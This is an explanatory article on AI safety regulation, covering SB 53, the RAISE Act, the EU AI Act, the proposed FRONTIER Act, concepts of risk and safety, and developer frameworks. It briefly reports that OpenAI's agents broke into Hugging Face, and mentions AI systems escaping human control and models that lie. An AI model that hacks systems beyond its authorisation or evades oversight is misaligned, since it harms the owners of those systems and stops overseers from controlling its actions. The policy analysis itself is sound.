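# AI safety as risk avoidance: external regulation versus developer self-regulation

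## Who can set and enforce AI safety rules

AI safety regulation is the set of public and private rules meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of the debate concerns the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known in the field as frontier developers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks for almost any user. The harms in dispute range from fraud and discrimination to what American legislators call catastrophic risk, usually defined as an event that causes more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

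Developers wrote the earliest rules. Starting with Anthropic in 2023, they published safety frameworks, which link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company promises to apply. Twenty firms signed similar commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Legislators then borrowed heavily from those documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same core in all of them: write a framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. The remaining dispute is over who should do the writing and checking, and who can make a company comply.

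### Four tasks, one scale

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon unless strong safeguards are in place. Someone has to set the rule by deciding how much help is too much and which safeguards are strong enough. Someone has to check compliance by testing the model and the safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway, someone needs the power to enforce the rule by stopping or punishing the company. And if people die, someone has to compensate their families, which enforcement does not do because a fine normally goes to the state.

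The main arrangements differ in who sets the rules and who enforces them. They can be ranked by how early, and to what extent, an outsider can overrule the company.

| Arrangement | Sets the rule | Checks compliance | Enforces | Compensates harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it chooses |
| After-the-fact liability | Courts and legislatures, through general duties such as reasonable care | Nobody in advance; claimants and courts after the harm | Courts, when someone sues | Developer or its insurer, on a court's order |
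| Supervised self-regulation | Industry body, subject to a public authority | Industry body or its auditors | Industry body, with the authority behind it | Courts, under separate law |
| External regulation | Legislature or regulator | Regulator, or inspectors it approves | Regulator or courts | Courts, unless a statute creates a fund |

Liability sits near the weak end of the range because a court normally acts only after someone has suffered harm and sued, even though a large enough judgment can ruin a company. Until then, the developer decides for itself what reasonable care means, though the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to decide carefully. Liability usually supplements the other arrangements rather than replacing them, so a company that writes its own safety rules can still be sued for negligence.

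### The laws in force

Real systems split the tasks of setting and enforcing rules, sometimes within a single clause. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Each company, rather than the state, chooses the thresholds for how dangerous a model may be, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks its own rules. This arrangement is weak when a framework is vague, because the developer has made few specific commitments that it could violate.

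That division came out of the defeat of a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and according to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revives that requirement. Legislators also put mandatory outside evaluation into drafts of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but removed it before the governors signed, although Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement. Most of the state laws that passed resemble what companies already do. This could reflect sensible consensus or the companies' influence, and the voting record alone is not enough to tell which.

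New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. Its structure is close to that of California's SB 53, but the reporting deadlines differ. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk. New York also gives oversight of developers to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which moves some of the checking to a permanent public body.

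The European Union has gone further towards external regulation. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and the Commission can designate others. European law also covers harms that the American statutes leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

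Companies still do much of the drafting under the Act, as they do in California. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet the Act's duties, and it asks each signatory to draw up its own framework and say which risks it will accept. But the Commission can reject a framework as inadequate, while California's attorney general can mostly only hold a company to what it wrote.

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. It relies on voluntary arrangements, including the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, and on older powers that officials can apply to AI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then considered mandatory review of such models before release, but in June it settled on an order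 that lets companies choose whether to offer the government early access. That same month, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a sister model, Fable. The government can evidently stop a model's distribution without a safety law, but it has no published standard that developers could use to know beforehand when it will do so.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

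The leading attempt to supply one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into tiers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and notify the Under Secretary of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
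- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Under Secretary and hire an outside auditor every year.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor that the Under Secretary licenses.

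The annual auditor checks whether a company kept to its framework. The licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The result of this cost-benefit test depends almost entirely on who makes the estimates. Congress would set the test, and the Under Secretary would set the minimum contents of a framework. The developer would choose the danger thresholds, and the assessor would propose the methods for judging the outcome, which would need approval when it applies for a licence.

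Each violation of the bill's reporting and audit duties could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Defying such an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison. A very large developer must also explain in writing how it will respond to its assessor's recommendations, but the bill sets no specific penalty for a poor response. Unless the Under Secretary's later rules close this gap, a company could leave a serious weakness in place as long as the danger was not imminent.

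The thresholds have a similar flaw because the Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them. If better methods make dangerous models cheaper to train, some could fall below the thresholds, which only Congress could lower.

The bill creates no compensation fund for victims and leaves claims against developers to existing law. Under the bill, an injured person could sue the licensed assessors only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct.

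### The dispute over state law

Preemption, in which a federal statute displaces state law, has been the most contested part of every federal proposal. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objection of Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that a president has no authority to cancel state statutes. The White House can still put political pressure on state legislators without that authority. In February it told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically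 opposed" to a Republican bill on safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died in the state senate.

The preemption clause in Obernolte and Trahan's proposal has gone through three versions. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that their June 2026 discussion draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The July bill narrowed the subject matter and dropped the time limit. Its Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for minors. The word "new" invites litigation because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office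 of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets, but governors had already signed the first two when she and Obernolte introduced the bill.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that reverses the clause. Under what she calls "floor preemption", the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. For example, a federal incident-reporting limit of 72 hours would replace California's 15-day limit, and New York's 72-hour limit would add little to it, but a state that required notice within 48 hours could keep its rule. A state might also require faster reports of fewer kinds of incident, and someone would have to decide whether that protects people more or less. It is unclear who would decide, because Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

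Industry's main argument against a floor is that rules should be uniform. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small firms. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025. The frontier safety statutes, by contrast, are a few laws that are already similar and bind only very large companies. One of Schruers's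 examples, conflicting rules on age verification, falls under a subject that the July bill would leave to the states anyway. The general argument for a single rulebook is reasonable, but it supports this clause only weakly.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, made the opposing case on the same panel. He argued that states can try out rules while Congress deliberates, and that a freeze would stop them from responding to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, criticizing the time limit in the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which sets no limit. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so his position is closer to Obernolte's than it might seem.

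Some safety advocates have been willing to trade state authority for a strong enough federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, he called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement that Capitol Releases published with the bill's announcement. Sponsors choose which endorsements to print, and Bullock added that flaws remained, but his change of mind suggests that some critics objected more to the breadth of preemption than to preemption itself.

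### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters may have had electricity bills in mind as well as safety, because data centres raise those bills, so the figure is a poor guide to support for any particular safety law.

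The result gave Trahan more leverage, because her party will decide which bills reach the House floor from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build their successors. But H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so she will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need roughly 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

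States face fewer obstacles. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. State attorneys general would enforce laws modeled on California's, and the July bill would also let them sue developers under federal law. Fiefia, newly elected to the Utah senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

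## What safety means: harm, risk and uncertainty

In its simplest sense, safety means avoiding negative impacts, so a safe product does not hurt people. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both depend on some version of this idea but leave much of it open. Anyone applying either one has to decide which impacts count as negative and how likely they may be, often with little evidence about the likelihood.

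Safety specialists have not agreed on a definition either. In *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) put that question to 518 people across North America, just over half of them safety professionals, and found no shared answer. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from construction, utilities, and oil and gas, so the survey is a poor guide to what software engineers think. But 45% of them had more than 20 years' experience, so people can evidently manage safety for decades without agreeing on what it is. Published definitions vary as much. One is "zero harm", while the international standards bodies ISO and IEC prefer "freedom from unacceptable risk".

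### Absolute and relative safety

Those two definitions set different standards. Under an absolute standard, something is safe only if it cannot cause harm. No car would meet that standard, because any journey can end in a crash. Under a relative standard, a car is safe if the risk of driving it is low enough.

Regulators generally use the relative standard. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, under which aviation is safe when its risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". The US Supreme Court likewise distinguished "safe" from "risk-free" in a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces. Safety also seems to be relative in ordinary speech. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often use "safe" in comparative forms such as "safer", which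 would make little sense if safety were all or nothing.

If safety meant the absence of any harm, no general-purpose AI model could be released, because a model that answers questions for millions of people will sometimes give a harmful answer. A developer that calls its model safe can therefore only mean that the risk is low enough, and the claim is incomplete until the developer says how low that is and who chose the level. A clean record is not a substitute for this information. Raheemy and colleagues note that several newer schools of safety research do not consider a system safe merely because nothing has gone wrong recently. A model released last month also has almost no record to judge.

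A risk can also be acceptable without being low. A dying patient may reasonably accept an operation that kills one patient in three because of what it might achieve, but the operation is not safe. The FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test likewise measures acceptability more than safety, because a model with a substantial catastrophic risk could pass if its estimated benefits were larger.

### Risk as expected harm

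To say whether a risk is low enough, one needs a way to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of the word, including an unwanted event, its cause and its probability. The standard technical meaning in many disciplines is expected harm, which entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. An analyst lists the bad outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds the results:

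Risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Expected harm is the sum of p × s over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of an outcome and s is its severity, which analysts often measure in deaths. Suppose an AI system that controls a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion that kills 100 people, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a leak that kills two. The explosion contributes 0.1 expected deaths and the leak 0.2, for a total of 0.3. According to the formula, an engineer with money to fix only one problem should fix the leak, even though the explosion would kill far more people.

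The main argument for the formula is that it works over many repetitions. If a country has millions of car journeys a day, the actual number of deaths will stay close to the expected number, so minimizing expected deaths also minimizes actual deaths. This reasoning is much weaker for events that can happen only once. A one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people means 10 expected deaths, so the formula ranks it as slightly better than the certain loss of 11 people. Many people would accept the arithmetic but disagree with the ranking, since such gambles won't be repeated often enough for the losses to average out.

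Simpler versions of the formula have the same feature. Transportstyrelsen reproduces a grid that scores probability and severity from 1 to 3 each and multiplies the two. A frequent minor event and a rare, very severe one both score 3, so an organization that used only the total would treat them alike.

Severity is also hard to put on one scale. Deaths are simple to count, but many of the harms that AI systems have already caused are not deaths. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Families went into debt and lost their homes, some couples divorced, and there were suicides. An analyst could give each of these harms a number, but would have to judge how bad it is to lose a home compared with a marriage, which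 no measurement could settle.

### Risk and uncertainty

The formula also needs probabilities, and often nobody has good estimates of them. Decision theorists say a decision is made under risk when the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table. They say it is made under uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or imprecise, or when some of the possible outcomes are unknown. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives choosing between two dinner parties as an everyday example of uncertainty. He argues that almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and that people who treat one as a decision under risk have chosen to simplify it.

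The simplification can lead to serious errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a billion. But the valves are in the same hall, so a single fire or a repeated maintenance error could disable them all. AI safeguards may share weaknesses in the same way. If a developer uses one model to answer questions and a close copy of it to screen the answers, a trick that works on the first may well work on the second. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then underestimate the chance that both fail.

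Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson concluded from such problems that safety is more than the opposite of risk. In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) argues that every evaluation of risk in a system of people and machines is an estimate, which can rest on good or poor knowledge. If two systems have the same estimated risk but engineers understand one much better, calling them equally safe ignores a difference that matters to anyone choosing between them. Safety therefore requires reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

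Engineering practice supports this view. Builders commonly make a bridge strong enough for two or three times the heaviest load they expect. According to Hansson, these margins, called safety factors, guard against unusually heavy loads and weak materials, which engineers can partly describe with statistics. They also guard against human error, mistakes in the theory and kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. It is hard to calculate an allowance for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong, so engineers add spare strength. Möller (2006), in *Safety and Decision-Making*, argues that several engineering principles of this kind make full sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty.

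Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, replied that this argument depends on a narrow definition of risk. If "risk" covers both the possible consequences of an activity and the uncertainty about them, a poorly understood system is riskier by definition, and safety is the opposite of risk after all. The disagreement is largely about words, since both sides would hesitate to call a system safe based on one unreliable estimate. But the definition matters in practice when legislators write it into law. An assessor could apparently meet the FRONTIER Act's test with a single best estimate of each risk and benefit, unless the Under Secretary's rules also required the assessor to say how reliable the estimates were.

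Möller also concludes that strictly objective safety is unattainable because people can judge safety only from what they currently know. He instead proposes an "intersubjective" concept, in which a judgement of safety must rest on more than one person's opinion. A developer that keeps its test results private makes this shared judgement difficult, even if its own staff have been careful.

### The ship without lifeboats

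Hansson uses a hypothetical ship to show what is at stake. The *Titanic* had a double-bottomed hull with sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed it could not sink, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and some 1,500 people died. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable. A risk analysis finds that the chance of sinking is extremely low, and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. The same money could save many more lives elsewhere. Hansson asks whether the engineer should leave the lifeboats out.

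Hansson thinks not, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. To use invented figures, suppose the ship carries 3,000 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sinking. Lifeboats that would rescue everyone save 0.03 expected lives, so if they cost $30 million, that is $1 billion per life. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious error, in which case the real chance of sinking is 1 in 100. The overall chance of sinking rises to about 11 in 100,000, and the cost per life falls to roughly $90 million. If the chance of a serious error is 10%, the cost per life falls to about $10 million. The case for lifeboats then depends mostly on how likely the analysts are to have made a serious error, which they cannot reliably estimate from their own analysis.

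Hansson's advice has no obvious stopping point. Any calculation may be wrong, including the one that shows there are enough lifeboats, so the same reasoning could justify a second set of lifeboats and an escort ship. Each addition would use money that might save lives in a better understood way. His example is persuasive partly because lifeboats are a familiar precaution that works whatever causes the ship to sink. It gives less support to expensive precautions against a single speculative danger.

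For an AI developer, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is an early barrier, like the hull. The ability to shut the model down is like the lifeboats, because it matters only after earlier precautions have failed. On Hansson's reasoning, a developer's confidence in its training methods would not justify omitting the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required.

### A measured risk and a guess

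The same problem arises in choosing between two AI models. For example, a hospital group might want a model to manage patient records, knowing that either candidate could corrupt a hospital's records during installation. Engineers have observed Model A in thousands of installations and put the chance at 1% per hospital. Model B is new. Its developer's best estimate is 0.5%, but there is so little evidence that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

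On the best estimates, B is twice as safe as A. Across 1,000 hospitals, A would corrupt the records of about 10 and B those of about 5. But if B's true rate is at the top of the range, B would corrupt the records of about 100.

How much that possibility should count depends on what the developer means by 0.5%. Bayesian decision theorists hold that a rational person can express all uncertainty in probabilities. On this view, if 0.5% is the average of every rate the developer considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is, the figure already includes the uncertainty and B has the lower expected harm. But 0.5% may only be the most likely rate. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the rate is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 8%. The average is then (0.8 × 0.5%) + (0.2 × 8%), or 2%, which is twice the rate for A. Anyone who checks a developer's risk estimate would need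 to know whether it is the weighted average or the most likely rate.

Even if 0.5% is a true average, the hospital group has a reason to prefer A. A high failure rate for B would affect every hospital that installed it, and 100 hospitals without records could overwhelm their neighbours in a way that 10 would not. But always choosing the better measured system would be a mistake. If engineers had measured A's failure rate at 9%, the precision of that figure would be a poor reason to buy A.

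The group could also try B in 50 hospitals with good backups. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 200, so a trial without failures would nearly rule out the worst case. The trial would allow a better informed choice without changing the model. This method suits harms that are small, frequent and reversible. Catastrophes can't be tested this way, so for the dangers that worry legislators most, the range of plausible estimates may stay wide until after the decision.

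### Safe against what?

People also disagree about which harms a designer should have to prevent, a question that Hansson puts as "safe against what?" He uses a bridge as an example. If the bridge collapses, people blame the engineers. But people also fall while climbing its arches, drop objects onto passing boats, commit crimes in its dark corners and jump from it to kill themselves. Traditionally, engineers have not been responsible for most of these other dangers. One argument for a wider duty is that designers can often solve problems that later users cannot, for example by building a higher railing. The argument against it is that no designer can foresee every use and misuse.

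AI developers face the same dispute over misuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, favour a narrow definition, under which AI safety means avoiding unintended harm and AI security means resisting deliberate attacks. They illustrate the distinction with the example of sending a message. A simple checksum, a number calculated from the message, reveals accidental errors, but an attacker can alter the message and recalculate the number. Stopping such an attacker requires cryptography. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, counts malicious use as a safety problem.

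The distinction between unintended and deliberate harm is useful for choosing tools, but it would make an odd boundary for regulation. One of the main dangers that developers' safety frameworks cover is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, which is a deliberate act. A regulator responsible only for unintended harm might have to ignore that danger. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems overlap, since an attacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash.

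Another distinction is between the model and everything around it. Dobbe draws on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry that was crossing the road. American investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Even if every part had worked as its makers intended, the driver would still have died. If safety belongs to the whole system, including its users and the organizations that deploy it, a developer that tests only its model can miss dangers that appear later, when a hospital or police force uses it. Someone who can observe those settings would have to look for these dangers.

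### Social and catastrophic harms

The dispute extends to what counts as AI safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These include social harms such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation, as well as catastrophes such as large-scale terrorism or the actions of an AI system that escapes human control.

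They reject two narrower views. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. The "Engineering Conception" limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, along with many proposals for regulation.

One argument against narrower views of safety is that they separate problems that belong together. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. Methods for testing or correcting a model often work regardless of how large the harm is, and some predicted catastrophes, such as the collapse of democratic institutions, are larger versions of harms that researchers already study. A second, practical argument is that if funders and governments define safety as preventing future catastrophe,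 they will pass over effective work on present harms and leave its experts out of policy discussions. Developers could also talk about safety in this narrow sense while resisting rules on the harms they cause now.

An obvious objection is that a broader field would spend less on preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would not have to, because work on catastrophic harm would receive priority if it reduced harm most, though they suspect that it would not. Their reply assumes that someone can make the comparison. A funder would have to weigh a well-documented harm, such as discrimination in lending, against a disaster of unknown probability that could kill millions, and the expected-harm formula is least reliable for this kind of comparison. Funders who doubt their ability to make it might sensibly reserve some money for catastrophic risks. This budget decision would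 not require them to exclude discrimination from AI safety.

A statute limited to catastrophic risk, like those of the American states, is likewise defensible if other laws deal with the remaining harms. Discrimination law, for instance, already applies to many decisions that companies make with AI. The danger is that a company that complies with such a statute will call its product "safe", and the public will understand the word in its broader sense.

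Even the Safety Conception leaves out much of what people want from AI governance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that accountability aims mainly at justice for people already harmed. They treat some kinds of explanation similarly. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm may deserve to know why, even if the explanation prevents no future mistake. This concession matters for self-regulation because even if a company prevented more harm than any government agency would, citizens could still reasonably object that nobody had authorized the company to make decisions for them.

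### Whether a safe system must also do good

Some critics think avoiding harm is too low a standard for AI in fields such as medicine, education and policing. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of high-stakes systems should also have to show positive outcomes. The researchers examined ten governance instruments, including the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A company can therefore comply with all ten even if its product helps nobody. They also worry that companies will aim only for the legal minimum.

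The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, and its survey of gaps also makes the case for the council's own solution, independent certification. The ten instruments are a varied selection, not a complete list. Still, the paper is right that there is no reason to accept a real risk from a system that brings no benefit.

Benefit is relevant to whether a risk is acceptable, but it is not part of safety. A model may be safe without being useful, and a medical model that saves many lives may still be dangerous to some patients. Keeping the two separate prevents developers from using a product's popularity as evidence that it is harmless. A requirement to prove benefit would also be much easier to apply to a system that reads X-rays than to a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a benefit, since a hospital might count shorter waiting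 times as a success while its patients cared more about seeing a doctor.

### Acceptable risk as a value judgement

Better measurement would settle some disputes about AI safety, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice or whether a new safeguard reduces the rate. But the people who make and use the measurements also have to decide how much evidence is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this choice with an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. The airline risks either delaying the flight needlessly or taking off with a faulty engine. Scientists usually guard most carefully against announcing effects that do not exist, but an airline should worry more about missing a real defect. A developer faces a similar choice when its tests give an unclear sign that a model could help someone make a weapon, and the right standard of proof depends on how bad each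 mistake would be.

Two risks of the same size can also differ morally. Smokers choose a danger that they would be right to resent if someone else imposed it on them. Steel-cable barriers on roads can reduce total deaths while making crashes more dangerous for motorcyclists, and the total is not enough to determine whether this is fair to them. When a company releases a powerful AI model, its shareholders and customers receive much of the benefit, while some of the risk falls on people who have never used the model and had no chance to refuse the risk.

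A developer and a regulator could therefore agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing some harm and still disagree about whether to release it. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because they already agree on the test results. Technical expertise makes people better at estimating a risk, but it gives them no special authority to accept that risk on behalf of others. The dispute over self-regulation is largely about who should make that decision.

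## The case for letting developers regulate themselves

Under self-regulation, the company that builds an AI model also decides how much risk the model may pose. Its staff write the safety rules, test the model against those rules and judge the results, and no outside body can overrule them. The largest developers do this through written procedures, and there is a serious argument for letting them keep control of those procedures.

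### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, is an example of these procedures. OpenAI starts by naming capabilities that could lead to severe harm. One is cybersecurity, because a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them but also help criminals attack many targets at once. For each capability, OpenAI's staff write a threat model describing how the harm could occur.

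They then set thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to create unprecedented ones. These thresholds are defined in words, so someone has to judge whether a test result meets them. Elon Musk's company xAI has tried a numerical threshold instead. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's framework rules out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A number leaves less room for argument, but it is only as useful as the test it is based on, and a model could pass an honesty test and still be dangerous in other ways.

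The next step is testing. In August 2026 OpenAI ran internal evaluations of Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. The company treated this unclear result as a warning.

The threshold determines which safeguards the company must apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. The earlier deadline makes sense because a model can do damage while its developer is testing it. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work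 to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

Finally, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and recommends whether to release the model, but OpenAI's management makes the decision. Management sometimes holds a model back. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

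OpenAI's Preparedness Framework largely lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, objects that this is a weak commitment without a stated level of assurance. OpenAI also chooses which harms the framework covers. It handles persuasion outside the framework, for example by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning, whereas European law counts large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk.

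### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that set common procedures but no common limit on risk. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". To carry this out, each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for these measures.

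| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
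| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is still self-regulation, even though it includes an outside auditor. Each company hires its own auditor, and nobody can penalize a company that ignores the findings. The auditor also checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what it intends, a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

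The timetable also has gaps. The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must cover.

Supporters can reply that a modest agreement is better than none. Six competitors accepted the same four layers at one meeting, while Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. But the agreement may have been easy to reach because, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

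### Who defends self-regulation

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of self-regulation. Trump said at the signing that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and promised the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. His main concern is the race with China, and his officials have long presented regulation as an obstacle to winning it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among his achievements a plan to remove "onerous regulations" that hold the country back. Other governments have moved in the same direction. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit's declaration in 2023 focused on safety and fair access.

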